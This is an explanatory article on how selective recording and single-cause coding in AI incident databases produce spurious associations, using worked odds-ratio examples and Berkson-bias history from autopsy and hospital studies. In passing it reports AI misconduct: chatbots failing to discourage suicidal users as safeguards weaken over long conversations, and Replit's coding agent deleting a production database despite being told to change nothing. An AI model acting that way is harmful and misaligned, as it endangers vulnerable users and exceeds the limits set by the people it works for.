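# Spurious risk-factor associations created by which AI failures get recorded

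## What is an AI incident record, and what would a pattern across records show?

An AI incident database is a collection of cases in which an AI system contributed to harm or near harm, such as a chatbot encouraging a suicidal user, a car braking hard on an open road, or a lawyer filing a brief with invented citations. Researchers sort these cases by features like the type of system, the setting and the age of the person harmed, then look for features that often occur together to try to learn what makes failures likely. But a case enters the database only after someone notices, reports and files it. If some kinds of case are more likely to be recorded than others, two features can look linked in the database, or seem to exclude each other, when no such relationship exists among all failures. Medical statisticians first found this error in autopsy and hospital records, and they call the hospital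 version Berkson's bias.

Suppose an analyst reads 200 records of harm linked with chatbots and notes whether each conversation was long and whether the user was under 18. (The numbers are invented.) Long conversations appear in 50 records and users under 18 in 60, but only 10 records have both, compared with about 15 expected by chance. The analyst might take this as a sign that being young protects people from whatever makes long conversations dangerous.

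That would be odd, because there are reasons to worry about each factor. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. The chatbot may point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, then many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have stopped. OpenAI was still working on risk that builds up over time when it published *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). Age is a concern because children are susceptible to persuasion and defer to anything that sounds like an authority, according to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026). One would expect the two factors together to be worse than either alone.

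### What one record contains

The AI Incident Database is a public archive that volunteers and researchers have built up since 2020. Its written standard for entries, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and in which an AI system "is implicated". "Alleged" means that the editors do not judge whether the claim is true. To decide whether a system is implicated, they apply a but-for test, asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. For an event to count as a near harm, something outside the AI system must have prevented the harm. An event counts if a bank clerk stops a transfer to a scammer who has cloned a relative's voice, but usually not if a robot detects its own fault and shuts down.

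The guide also distinguishes reports from records. A report is a source document, such as a news article or a court filing. A record is the editors' short account of the event, and it can be linked to many reports. It contains a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters, and the names of the system's developer and deployer, the parties harmed and the systems involved. A chatbot's false or offensive answer does not qualify by itself, so editors look for a consequence, such as reliance on the answer, psychological injury or a disclosure of private information.

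Other collections use different criteria. The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, keeps a monitor that also includes hazards, which its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines as events that could plausibly lead to an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes the definition used by AIAAIC, an independent repository, under which an incident is a sudden event "that becomes public". That definition excludes events that stay private.

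An incident record can also include coded factors, the features that an analyst can count. One coding form, the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, has fields for the sector, the location, the number of people injured and killed, whether the AI was inside a physical machine, and how far a human could oversee it. It has no field for the length of a conversation. Its field for minors records whether the incident disproportionately affected or targeted a minor, not the user's age, so a "no" does not mean the user was an adult. The coding is also incomplete. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents, of which 214 had codes from this scheme. The paper adds that some facts cannot be recovered because the logs no longer exist or never did.

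In a worked example from Jiao and colleagues, a fourteen-year-old boy formed a relationship with a chatbot persona on Character.AI over several months and died by suicide. They code the harm to the individual as loss of life, the harm to society as damage to public health, and the main failure as overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design. They note the missing crisis procedure as a contributing failure but leave it out of the counts, because each incident gets a single primary failure code. The length of the relationship appears only in the narrative, so an analyst studying conversation length has to search the text, and will find it only where a journalist or a lawyer thought it worth mentioning. Newer schemes include more detail, and *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) would require fields for the mechanism by which an AI agent failed. These fields would improve the description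 of recorded cases but would not change which cases get recorded.

### What people want from many records

McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, modeled the AI Incident Database on aviation. The American aviation accident database indexes each crash by weather, aircraft, operator and phase of flight. McGregor credits such systematic records with much of the fall in deaths per passenger mile, which he puts at 81-fold since 1970. He intended the AI database first for product managers, risk officers and engineers who want to know what can go wrong with a system like theirs. One true case is enough for that purpose. A product manager can learn from a children's video service that recommended disturbing clips, regardless of how the case came to light or how many others never did.

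He also wanted researchers to follow incidents "at the population level", which is much more demanding. Sidhu and colleagues describe the hope that analysis across many incidents may reveal patterns, recurring contributors and emerging risks. For instance, it could show whether models without certain safeguards appear disproportionately often in cases of harm. Prevention efforts would then focus on the areas where these factors cluster.

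Jiao and colleagues count how often each type of failure occurs together with each type of harm in 1,331 incidents involving children, and they base five policy priorities on the patterns. For example, overreliance or misleading design is the primary failure in 146 incidents, 49 of which involve psychological harm to the child. They cite those 146 incidents as part of their case for switching off companion-style features for minors by default. They treat a co-occurrence as a documented association without claiming a causal mechanism, and they warn that reporting favours acute events that make news or lead to lawsuits. But setting these priorities still requires a judgement about causes, because switching off a feature prevents harm only if the feature contributes to it.

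### The two-by-two table and the odds ratio

The invented chatbot records fit into a table with two rows and two columns.

| | Under 18 | 18 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Long conversation | 10 | 40 |
| Short conversation | 50 | 100 |

Among the under-18s, the odds that a recorded conversation was long are 10 to 50, or 0.2. Among adults they are 40 to 100, or 0.4. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second, and multiplying along the table's diagonals gives it directly: (10 × 100) / (40 × 50) = 0.5. A value of 1 means the two factors have no association. Above 1, they occur together more often than expected by chance, and below 1, less often. The ratio is the same whether we start from age or from length.

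An odds ratio of 0.5 shows an association but not its cause. Being young might protect users, or young users may have fewer long conversations of any kind, harmful or not, because they have school in the morning. Finding out would require data on the source population, meaning all uses of chatbots, but the database leaves out the great majority, in which nothing went wrong.

The pattern can also come from a confounder, a third variable that affects both factors. For example, a homework helper would attract many young users for brief sessions, so youth and short conversations would appear together even though neither caused the other. A confounder can also create the opposite pattern. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that apps built around chatbot characters are popular with teenagers and designed to be particularly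 engaging, which would link youth to long conversations. Researchers can address a confounder by comparing like with like, such as young and adult users of the same app.

A collider is a common effect of two factors, whereas a confounder is a common cause. Entry into a database can easily be a collider. If a newspaper covered chatbot cases only when the victim was a child or the transcript ran to thousands of messages, a collection made from its pages would include children with both long and short conversations, but no adults with short ones. The bottom right cell of the table would be empty and the odds ratio would be zero, so long conversations would appear to be associated with adult victims, whatever the true association among the failures. Real filters are less absolute, and how far they distort the odds ratio depends on how the two factors combine to affect a case's chance of being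 recorded.

Analysts usually remove the effect of a confounder by comparing cases that share the same value of it, but doing this with a collider produces the distortion. An incident database contains only cases with the value "recorded", so anyone who analyses it is already comparing cases that share one value of a collider, before choosing any method.

### Wrong counts and wrong associations

An incident database can miss most failures without its patterns being misleading. Discussions of incident data often treat missing failures and misleading patterns as a single complaint.

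The counts are clearly far too low. The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* says its contents should be treated as representative of "public incidents" only. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm in an American user, or failed to discourage them, and found two records for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Using percentages published by OpenAI and data on user numbers and web traffic, they estimate that there were about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Over the same period, conversations in which users sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm grew from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from roughly 60% to a third while the number of records rose sixfold. Mengesha and colleagues note that a raw count mixes how readily people report,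 how much they use the systems and how often a given use does harm.

An odds ratio can stay accurate even when this many failures go unrecorded. The next table compares the 200 invented records with two different sets of failures that could have produced them.

| | Recorded | Failures, if recording is even | Failures, if recording is uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, under 18 | 10 | 100 | 200 |
| Long, 18 or over | 40 | 400 | 400 |
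| Short, under 18 | 50 | 500 | 500 |
| Short, 18 or over | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Odds ratio | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

With even recording, one failure in ten reaches the database, whatever its type. The count is too low by a factor of ten, but the odds ratio is correct because the same fraction is missing from every cell. The odds ratio would still be correct if the database caught cases with minors at twice the rate of cases with adults, because both counts for minors would double. It becomes wrong when a combination of factors is recorded at a different rate than the separate effects of those factors would predict. In the last column, families of minors with long conversations keep the matter private more often than others do, so only one such failure in twenty is recorded. Age and conversation length are unrelated among the failures in that column, but the odds ratio in the records is 0.5.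 A reader can't tell from the 200 records alone which of the two situations produced them.

More records of the same kind do not help. With 200 records, the 95% confidence interval, which accounts only for chance, runs from 0.23 to 1.08, so a cautious analyst would not yet claim a link. With 800 records that arrive by the same routes and split in the same proportions, it runs from 0.34 to 0.74. If recording is uneven in the way the last column assumes, the true value is 1, which the narrower interval excludes, so the analyst would be confident of a link that does not exist.

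First-hand and second-hand accounts of AI harm can show different patterns. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 accounts that a support group had gathered through a web form, 95 from people who said a chatbot had harmed them and 90 from relatives, partners and friends. Under-18s make up 12 of the 95 first-hand accounts but only 1 of the 90 second-hand ones. Intensive use, meaning most waking hours or repeated sessions of eight hours or more, was more common in the second-hand accounts (28 of 90) than in the first-hand ones (14 of 95). Morrin and colleagues suggest that people in the middle of a delusion may not recognise or report it, and that relatives may write in about the more severe or conspicuous cases.

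Suppose age and intensive use were unrelated within each group of accounts. Pooling all 185 accounts, and counting those without a stated age as adult, would still give an expected odds ratio of about 0.63. Young people were mostly in one group and intensive users were more often in the other, which alone would make youth and intensive use appear negatively associated.

Press coverage probably creates the opposite association. Mengesha and colleagues note that the suicides that made headlines often involved teenagers who had confided in a chatbot over thousands of messages. An analyst might well conclude from press reports that youth and long conversations tend to occur together, and from the support group's records that they don't, even if both sources drew on the same set of failures.

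## How can two unrelated factors look linked among recorded failures?

Epidemiologists often work through this kind of problem with a causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. Suppose factor A is a long conversation and factor B is a user under 18, and the two are unrelated, meaning that neither causes the other and no third variable causes both. If journalists take more interest in long conversations and in young users, the diagram has arrows from A and B to "recorded", but none between A and B. "Recorded" is then a collider, a variable that two arrows point to, and it has the same value for every failure in the database.

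*A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004) explains the effect with a gene variant and smoking, which both cause heart disease but are unrelated in the general population. Among people with heart disease, those without the variant are more likely to smoke than those with it, because something else caused their disease and smoking is one possible cause. Records of AI failures can work the same way. If a recorded conversation was short, its length probably did not attract the journalist who reported it, which makes it more likely that the user's age did.

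This reasoning leads to a negative association. Other filters lead to a positive association or none, although the diagram looks the same in every case. The sign and size of the association depend on the failures' chances of being recorded.

### The formula for the error

All uses of a system fall into four groups according to whether A and B are present. In the table, the first digit stands for A and the second for B, so N10 is the number of uses with A but not B. The chance that a use fails is f, and the chance that a failure is recorded in the database is r.

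| | Uses | Chance of failing | Chance of recording a failure | Expected records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both factors | N11 | f11 | r11 | N11 × f11 × r11 |
| A only | N10 | f10 | r10 | N10 × f10 × r10 |
| B only | N01 | f01 | r01 | N01 × f01 × r01 |
| Neither | N00 | f00 | r00 | N00 × f00 × r00 |

The odds ratio among records is the cross-product of the last column: "both" times "neither", divided by "A only" times "B only". Written out, that is

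(N11 f11 r11 × N00 f00 r00) / (N10 f10 r10 × N01 f01 r01).

Collecting the N's, the f's and the r's separately gives three fractions multiplied together:

(N11 N00 / N10 N01) × (f11 f00 / f10 f01) × (r11 r00 / r10 r01).

The N's give the odds ratio in the source population, which covers all uses, failed or not. The f's give the failure ratio, F, and the r's give the recording ratio, R. So

**odds ratio among records = odds ratio in the source population × F × R.**

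In *The Directions of Selection Bias*, Jiang and Ding (2016) prove the result for a single filter and describe it as well known. An AI incident passes through two filters, because the system has to fail and then someone has to record the failure. The same step therefore applies twice.

R does not depend on the overall level of recording. If every r were half as large, the numerator and denominator of R would both shrink to a quarter, and R would stay the same. This is why neither a low recording rate nor having more records from the same channels changes the odds ratio.

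### Three recording rules

Suppose a chatbot has 10,000,000 sessions. Factors A and B are each present in 10% of sessions, independently of each other, and 1% of sessions fail whether or not either factor is present. That makes 100,000 failures, among which the odds ratio between A and B is 1. The source odds ratio and F are both 1, so any association among the records comes from R alone. The table applies three recording rules to the same failures, with the recording probability in brackets.

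| | Both | A only | B only | Neither | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All failures | 1,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 81,000 | 1 |
| Either factor draws attention | 198 (0.1981) | 981 (0.109) | 981 (0.109) | 810 (0.01) | 0.17 |
| Effects multiply | 250 (0.25) | 450 (0.05) | 450 (0.05) | 810 (0.01) | 1 |
| Only the combination is news | 200 (0.20) | 180 (0.02) | 180 (0.02) | 810 (0.01) | 5 |

Two unrelated factors, A and B, can look linked among recorded failures when each draws attention to the failures it affects. In a hypothetical example, A is present in 10% of all failures, whether or not B is present. Every failure has a 1% chance of reaching the database by some ordinary route, and each factor adds a separate route with a 10% chance. A failure with both factors goes unrecorded with probability 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.8019, so 19.81% of these failures are recorded. As a result, A appears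 in 17% of the records with B and 55% of those without B.

Failures with both factors are the most likely to be recorded, yet the two factors appear negatively associated in the database. This happens because each factor alone already makes recording 10.9 times as likely. To keep the odds ratio at 1, the two together would have to make recording about 119 times as likely (10.9 × 10.9), which is impossible because it would mean recording 119% of the failures with both factors. Even if the database included all 1,000 of these failures, the odds ratio would rise only to 0.84.

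When the effects of A and B on the chance of recording multiply, each factor makes recording five times as likely, whether or not the other is present. A appears in 36% of records but only 10% of failures, so the records are far from representative, but the association between A and B is still the same as among all failures.

When only the combination of factors draws attention, the database holds 200 cases with both, almost the same number as when either factor is enough to draw attention. The odds ratio is 5 instead of 0.17 because far fewer cases with a single factor were recorded. A large number of recorded cases with both factors therefore doesn't show whether the odds ratio is too high or too low, which depends just as much on how many cases with one factor went unrecorded.

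### When the error is positive, negative or zero

Compare each group's chance of being recorded with that of failures that have neither factor:

- R is 1 if r11/r00 equals (r10/r00) × (r01/r00), so that the effects of the factors multiply.
- R is below 1 if r11/r00 is smaller than that product.
- R is above 1 if r11/r00 is larger than that product.

*The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables* (Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn, 2016) derives the same conditions and shows that they hold on the odds-ratio scale even when A and B are already associated in the source population. R then multiplies the existing odds ratio.

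A factor that does not affect recording creates no error. If r11 equals r01 and r10 equals r00, A has no effect on recording, and R is 1 however strongly B affects it. Both equalities must hold, so A must have no effect whether B is present or absent. An editor who ignores conversation length for adults but considers it for children does not meet this condition.

Suppose a failure with neither factor has a 1% chance of being recorded, and each factor adds four percentage points, so the chance is 5% with one factor and 9% with both. Then R is 0.09 × 0.01 / (0.05 × 0.05) = 0.36. Jiang and Ding prove that when effects add and both factors push recording in the same direction, R is always below 1. R can still be below 1 when the combined effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects. In a case adapted from one of their examples, the chances are 0.25 with neither factor, 0.4 and 0.6 with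 one, and 0.8 with both. The 0.8 is higher than the 0.75 that adding would give but lower than the 0.96 that multiplying would give, and R is 0.83.

If one factor raises the chance that a failure is recorded, the other lowers it, and their effects add, the error is positive. Suppose the baseline chance is 5%, a long transcript adds five points because it gives a journalist material, and a confidentiality agreement subtracts three. The chances are then 10% with only the transcript, 2% with only the agreement and 7% with both, so R is 1.75. Long transcripts and confidentiality agreements would seem to go together. An analyst who coded "no agreement" instead of "agreement" would get the inverse, 0.57, from the same records, so the sign of the error depends on how the factors are coded.

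Hernán and colleagues distinguish "or" mechanisms from "and" mechanisms. If either of two causes is enough to produce an effect, the causes are negatively associated among the cases where it occurred. If the effect requires both, they are positively associated. A standard causal diagram does not show which mechanism applies, so predicting the sign of the association between two factors that influence recording also requires knowing how they combine.

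The association can also be distorted among unrecorded failures. Nguyen and colleagues prove that when two unrelated factors push a collider (here, whether a failure is recorded) in the same direction, the bias is negative in at least one of the two groups, recorded or unrecorded. In the worked example, when only the combination of factors is newsworthy, the odds ratio is 5 among recorded failures and 0.82 among unrecorded ones. When the factors' effects on the chance of being recorded multiply, the odds ratio is 1 among recorded failures and again 0.82 among unrecorded ones. When either factor draws attention through a separate route, the odds ratio is exactly 1 among unrecorded failures, and only the recorded ones show a distorted association.

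### Why use the odds ratio?

Analysts often report a simpler measure, such as how much more common A is among records with B than among records without it. Selective recording can distort this ratio even when R is 1. Suppose 2,000 failures have both factors, 9,000 have only A, 9,000 have only B and 81,000 have neither, giving an odds ratio of 2. A is present in 18% of the failures with B and 10% of those without, a ratio of 1.82. If the effects on recording multiply as before, the records number 500, 450, 450 and 810, in the same order. The odds ratio is still 2, but the ratio of the two percentages falls to 1.47.

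In *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*, Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025) explain the difference with a model in which the logarithm of the chance of selection is δ0 + δ1A + δ2B + δ3AB. The last term is the interaction, the extra effect of having both factors beyond their separate effects. The error in the odds ratio depends only on that term, and R equals e to the power of δ3. For the three recording rules, δ3 is about −1.79, 0 and 1.61. The ratio of percentages also depends on one of the separate effects, so it can be wrong even when δ3 is zero. Gkatzionis and colleagues find that the interaction also drives the error in the slopes of linear and Poisson regressions, so an analyst cannot avoid the problem by measuring conversation length in messages instead of classifying it as long or short.

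### How large can the error be?

If the two factors' effects on the chance of being recorded add together, R depends on how much each factor alone multiplies that chance. The table assumes both factors have the same effect.

| Each factor alone multiplies the chance by | R |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.19 |

Weak effects on recording create little bias, and the bias is also limited when only one of the effects is weak. For example, if A multiplies the chance of recording by 10 and B multiplies it by only 1.1, R is 0.92. Similarly, in simulations from *Collider Bias Is an Insufficient Explanation for the Inverse Obesity Paradox*, a study of prostate cancer, with no interaction on selection (measured there in odds), the bias was substantial only when all the effects that led to it were strong.

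When failures make the news only if two factors occur together, each factor considered separately can double the chance of recording while the error in their apparent association is fivefold. Evidence that each factor has only a modest effect on press coverage is therefore not reassuring unless it also covers cases with both.

There is some reason to expect negative errors when recording is rare. Nguyen and colleagues show that when two factors shift the chance of recording in the same direction, a lower chance for cases with neither factor leaves more room for a negative error and less for a positive one. Suppose a database records 1% of failures with neither factor and 20% of failures with both, and each factor alone has the same effect. The error is negative if the database records more than about 4.5% of failures with just one factor and positive if it records less, so most of the range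 from 1% to 20% gives a negative error. But these are possible recording rates, not real ones, and a press that mainly reports unusual combinations of factors could easily produce a positive error.

### Failure is also a collider

In the example so far, A and B have no effect on whether a session fails. Researchers usually study factors because they suspect an effect, and if there is one, the arrows from A and B also point to "failed", which makes it a collider. An incident database contains only failed sessions, so an analyst sees only one value of that collider, even if the database records every failure.

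Nguyen and colleagues borrow an example about a party with 100 guests. Half ate tainted sandwiches and got food poisoning. Ten had flu, including five who had eaten the sandwiches, so food poisoning and flu were unrelated. Suppose that both illnesses always cause a fever and that nothing else does. A complete list of the feverish guests then has 5 with both illnesses, 45 with only food poisoning, 5 with only flu and none with neither. The odds ratio on this list is zero, because any feverish guest who avoided the sandwiches must have had flu. If 20% of the 45 guests with neither illness had a fever for some other reason, the odds ratio would be 0.2.

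Medical researchers face this problem when they study how a disease progresses, because they can only include people who have it. *Strategies to investigate and mitigate collider bias* explains that this restriction can create associations between risk factors that are independent in the source population.

The next example uses the same 10,000,000 sessions, but each factor now raises the chance of failure, which is 1% with neither factor, 5% with either one alone and 9% with both.

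| | Sessions | Chance of failing | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both factors | 100,000 | 9% | 9,000 |
| A only | 900,000 | 5% | 45,000 |
| B only | 900,000 | 5% | 45,000 |
| Neither | 8,100,000 | 1% | 81,000 |

R is 1 when every failure is recorded. F is 0.09 × 0.01 / (0.05 × 0.05) = 0.36, so the odds ratio among the 180,000 failures is also 0.36. A is present in 17% of the failures with B and 36% of those without it. A raises the chance of failure by four percentage points whether or not B is present, and sessions with both factors fail most often. But someone who had only the register might conclude that A protects users who have B.

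F measures how A's effect on the chance of failing changes when B is present. A multiplies that chance by 5 without B and by 1.8 with B, so F is 1.8 divided by 5, or 0.36. Researchers can use F under some conditions to study joint effects, but it does not show whether either factor is harmful. F would also be 0.36 if all four chances of failing were a tenth as large, or if both factors were protective and the chance of failing fell from 9% with neither to 1% with both.

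A complete register of failures is therefore not enough to show whether two factors are related in use or whether either one causes harm. An analyst also needs data on the sessions that did not fail. In this example, the analyst would then find that A is present in 10% of all sessions but 30% of failures.

Selective recording then multiplies this error by its own, R. If only failures with both factors are newsworthy, R is 5 and the odds ratio among records is 0.36 × 5 = 1.8, so the association changes from negative to positive. If either factor is enough to draw attention, the odds ratio falls to 0.06. If R were about 2.8, the two errors would cancel and the factors would seem unrelated, so an odds ratio of 1 among records is not evidence that failures were recorded evenly.

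### Recording that depends on severity

Journalists may cover the worst outcomes without considering conversation length or age as such. If A and B both make a failure more severe, whether it gets recorded still depends on them indirectly. The diagram then has arrows from A and B to "severe", and from "severe" to "recorded".

Hernán and colleagues include this structure in their heart disease example by adding a drug that doctors prescribe after a heart disease diagnosis. The gene variant and smoking are associated among people who take the drug, even though both affect the prescription only through the disease.

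Suppose that, among the earlier example's 100,000 failures, in which A and B are unrelated, 10% of those with neither factor are severe, 40% of those with one and 70% of those with both. Suppose also that the database records 20% of severe failures and 1% of mild ones, regardless of A or B. The chance of being recorded is then 2.9% for failures with neither factor, 8.6% for those with one and 14.3% for those with both, so R is 0.56.

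Analyzing severe and mild cases separately does not remove the spurious link between A and B, because severity here is a collider rather than a confounder. The odds ratio is 0.44 among the severe records and 0.75 among the mild ones, though A and B are unrelated among all the failures.

The mild cases can even decide the sign. Suppose 10% of failures are severe with neither factor, 30% with one and 80% with both, which is more than adding would give (50%) but less than multiplying would (90%). The database still catches 20% of the severe failures. The odds ratio then depends on what share of the mild ones it catches:

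| Share of mild failures recorded | Odds ratio among records |
|---|---|
| None | 0.89 |
| 1% | 1.05 |
| 5% | 1.22 |

Nguyen and colleagues show that this reversal can happen only when the factors' combined effect is between additive and multiplicative. The error is always negative below that range and always positive above it, regardless of how the database treats mild cases. Within the range, an association could change sign if the database began to accept less serious incidents, even if the failures themselves stayed the same.

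According to *Collider stratification bias II*, a review of the debate about how large these errors are in practice, the errors should be smaller when the variables do not both affect the collider directly. The severity example fits this, because R would be 0.44 if the database accepted only severe failures, but it also accepts mild ones, which bring R closer to 1.

### One primary cause per incident

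A recorded case can also lose one of its factors when someone codes it, because many coding schemes, like that of Jiao and colleagues, allow only one primary cause per incident.

When a report names several causes, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) record the one closest to the agent's decision in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, a catalogue of failures by AI agents (programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools). They classify deleting the wrong database as "wrong target" even if the task was also unclear. Among studies of faults in AI cloud services, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) uses the cause that appears earliest in the incident summary, while *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) uses the most prominent one.

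All of these rules leave the "both" cell of the table empty. Suppose A and B are now two causes of failure in the 1,960 records from the example in which effects multiply. The true counts are 250 with both, 450 with A only, 450 with B only and 810 with neither, for an odds ratio of 1. If a coder who has to pick one cause splits the 250 evenly, the counts become 0, 575, 575 and 810, and the odds ratio is zero. It would be zero however the coder split the 250, and however strong the true association was.

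In the catalogue of Wang and colleagues, for example, 27 of 199 incidents have the root cause "unchecked authority", meaning that the agent took a high-impact action for which a human process would require a confirmation or a limit, and 25 have "wrong target". If the two were unrelated and coders could choose both, about three incidents would have both labels. None do, because coders could choose only one root cause per incident, and this rule alone produces a correlation of −0.15 between the labels. This does not undermine the results of Wang and colleagues, who draw no conclusion about how root causes relate to each other, but it would mislead anyone who reused the labels to study those relationships.

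Real incidents often have several plausible causes. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database. According to Wang and colleagues, the agent had been told not to change anything, but its task seemed to require altering the database, and it had the credentials to do so on the live system. When they had another model relabel 72 real-world incidents without seeing the original labels, it chose the same root cause in 55, so choosing a single cause evidently leaves room for judgement.

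The error can also spread to factors that have no such restriction. Suppose the coder always picks A when both causes are present, and that a third factor, such as an agent running unattended, appears in 60% of the records with A and 20% of those without, regardless of B. Unattended running and B are unrelated in these records. But because the coder records every case with both causes as A, only 20% of the records coded as B involve an unattended agent, compared with 39% of the rest. The odds ratio between B and unattended running drops from 1 to 0.40. A consistent tie-breaking rule makes the codes more reproducible, but it also makes this distortion systematic.

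Mutually exclusive categories are attractive because their counts add up to the number of incidents. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether incident categories can be made mutually exclusive and complete without becoming too coarse to be informative. Even if they can, exclusivity makes it harder to study how causes combine, because each incident is assigned to only one category.

Coding every contributing cause avoids the forced zero that single-cause coding gives to all causes but one. The instructions for grouping incidents in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) ask for every distinct failure mode that the record supports, and forbid singling out a primary one. American death certificates similarly list contributing conditions as well as one underlying cause. *Heterogeneity in proportional cardiovascular co-listing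 on cancer death certificates* points out that heart disease would not appear in a single-cause analysis of deaths attributed to cancer. The full lists are useful for finding associations among causes of death, according to *Mortality, morbidity and health in developed societies*, though official tabulations rarely use them. Multiple coding still depends on the source material, so if a news report mentions only one of two causes, the coder will mark the other as absent.

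## What have hospital and autopsy samples shown?

Doctors encountered this error decades before anyone collected AI failures, because hospital files and autopsy reports are also selective, covering only people who were hospitalized or autopsied. In the late 1920s, the error led a well-known biologist to propose treating cancer with tuberculin, a preparation made from tuberculosis bacteria.

### Cancer and tuberculosis at Johns Hopkins

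In *On the Pathological Relations Between Cancer and Tuberculosis*, Raymond Pearl studied 816 people whose autopsies at Johns Hopkins Hospital had revealed a malignant tumour. He matched each with a person of the same age, sex and race whose autopsy had revealed none. Active tuberculosis was present in 6.6% of the people with tumours and 16.3% of the controls, an odds ratio of about 0.36.

He also compared tumour rates in people with and without tuberculosis. Of 886 people with florid tuberculosis, meaning extensive active disease such as ulcers in the lungs or meningitis, 11 had a malignant tumour, compared with 82 of 886 matched people with no trace of tuberculosis (odds ratio 0.12). None of the women with florid tuberculosis had a tumour. Active tuberculosis was less common among people with tumours in every decade of age, in both sexes and in both of the racial groups he compared. He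 added that death statistics for the general population showed a similar pattern.

Pearl concluded that tuberculosis and cancer had a "definite and marked incompatibility or antagonism", and suggested giving tuberculin to patients with inoperable cancer. The ideal patient would have a biopsy-confirmed recurrence. He thought the evidence would have real significance if the tumour shrank after tuberculin alone.

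By February 1929, doctors had begun treating selected cancer patients with tuberculin, according to the Hokitika Guardian's *T.B. and Cancer* (1929). *The Cancer Scourge*, published in the same New Zealand newspaper that October, reported on seven patients second-hand, through the Australian bacteriologist Thomas Cherry. Surgeons had removed each patient's tumour twice, and it had come back both times. After tuberculin injections, two patients had returned to work "cured", three were regaining their health and two had disappeared, though Cherry believed that all seven were alive. This is very weak evidence that the injections had any effect, because there were no untreated patients for comparison and two of the seven were lost to follow-up.

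The apparent antagonism between cancer and tuberculosis came from the choice of controls. The controls did not have cancer, but all of them had died, and many were in the sample because tuberculosis had killed them. In *Advances in Quantitative Methods in Epidemiology* (1980), Lilienfeld called the association spurious and attributed it to the higher chance of autopsy among people with active tuberculosis. Matching on age, sex and race could not remove this bias because matching addresses confounders, and the bias came from selecting on a collider, whether a person was autopsied.

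Selection alone could produce an association of this size, even if tuberculosis and cancer were unrelated among the living. Most of the cancer patients would have died of their cancer, so tuberculosis would have made little difference to whether they came to autopsy. Among people without cancer, active tuberculosis would have had to make death and autopsy about 2.8 times as likely to produce an odds ratio of 0.36, and florid tuberculosis about eight times as likely to produce 0.12. Both figures are plausible because doctors had no antibiotics for tuberculosis at the time.

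In Pearl's own results, healed tuberculosis, which leaves scars and calcified spots but does not kill, was equally common in people with and without tumours. This is what we would expect if selection caused the negative association, because a healed lesion does not bring anyone to autopsy. The finding is not conclusive, since a real antagonism might also depend on active infection, which is presumably how Pearl understood it. He also found no difference between the groups in pleural adhesions (scars around the lungs) or emphysema. The adhesions fit the selection account well, but emphysema fits less well because it can be fatal.

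Other evidence that seemed to support an antagonism between tuberculosis and cancer came from a similarly selected sample. According to *The Cancer Scourge*, Cherry recalled a Melbourne pathologist who found the two diseases together so seldom at post-mortem that the museum kept specimens showing both as curios. This agreed with the Baltimore finding, but both samples included only people who had died. Francis Carter Wood, a cancer researcher at Columbia University, explained the death statistics differently in the Hokitika Guardian, pointing out that tuberculosis kills the young and cancer the old. When fewer people die of tuberculosis, more live long enough to develop cancer, so the two death rates move in opposite directions without any antagonism inside the body.

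### Other pairs of lethal diseases

A Professor Henschen made the same mistake with arteriosclerosis, the hardening of the arteries, when he claimed from autopsy data that it was negatively correlated with cancer. In *Observations by a statistical watchdog*, Taube (2021) recalls that he and a physician, Willem van der Linden, answered this claim around the end of the 1950s with a simple numerical example. The two diseases were unrelated in the example's population, but different risks of dying were enough to produce the correlation among the dead. Taube and van der Linden called this effect "competition among fatality rates".

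Conn, Snyder and Atterbury (1979), in *The Berkson bias in action*, credit Mainland with showing that any two diseases that can each kill will appear together at autopsy less often than expected from their separate frequencies. They had to allow for this when they studied how often bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining, accompanies cirrhosis of the liver. Because the expected error is negative, finding two lethal diseases together more often than expected at autopsy is more interesting than finding them together less often.

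Sackett (1979), in *Bias in Analytic Research*, also lists a "popularity bias", in which interest in a condition affects which patients come to surgery or autopsy. If two conditions attracted little interest separately but a lot together, they would appear more strongly associated in these samples than they are, as in the earlier example where only the combination of factors was news.

### Berkson's hospital patients

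In 1946 the statistician Joseph Berkson showed that samples of living hospital patients have the same problem, using gallbladder disease and diabetes as his example. He first compared hospital studies with laboratory experiments. An experimenter divides animals into groups before treating one group, whereas a hospital investigator starts counting after the diseases have developed and the patients have arrived. Both produce the same kind of two-by-two table and use the same arithmetic, but the hospital table also reflects whatever brought the patients in.

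In *An analysis of Berkson's bias in case-control studies*, Feinstein, Walter and Horwitz trace the bias to the "probabilistic union" of different hospitalisation rates. Each illness gives a person a separate chance of entering hospital, so someone with two illnesses has two chances.

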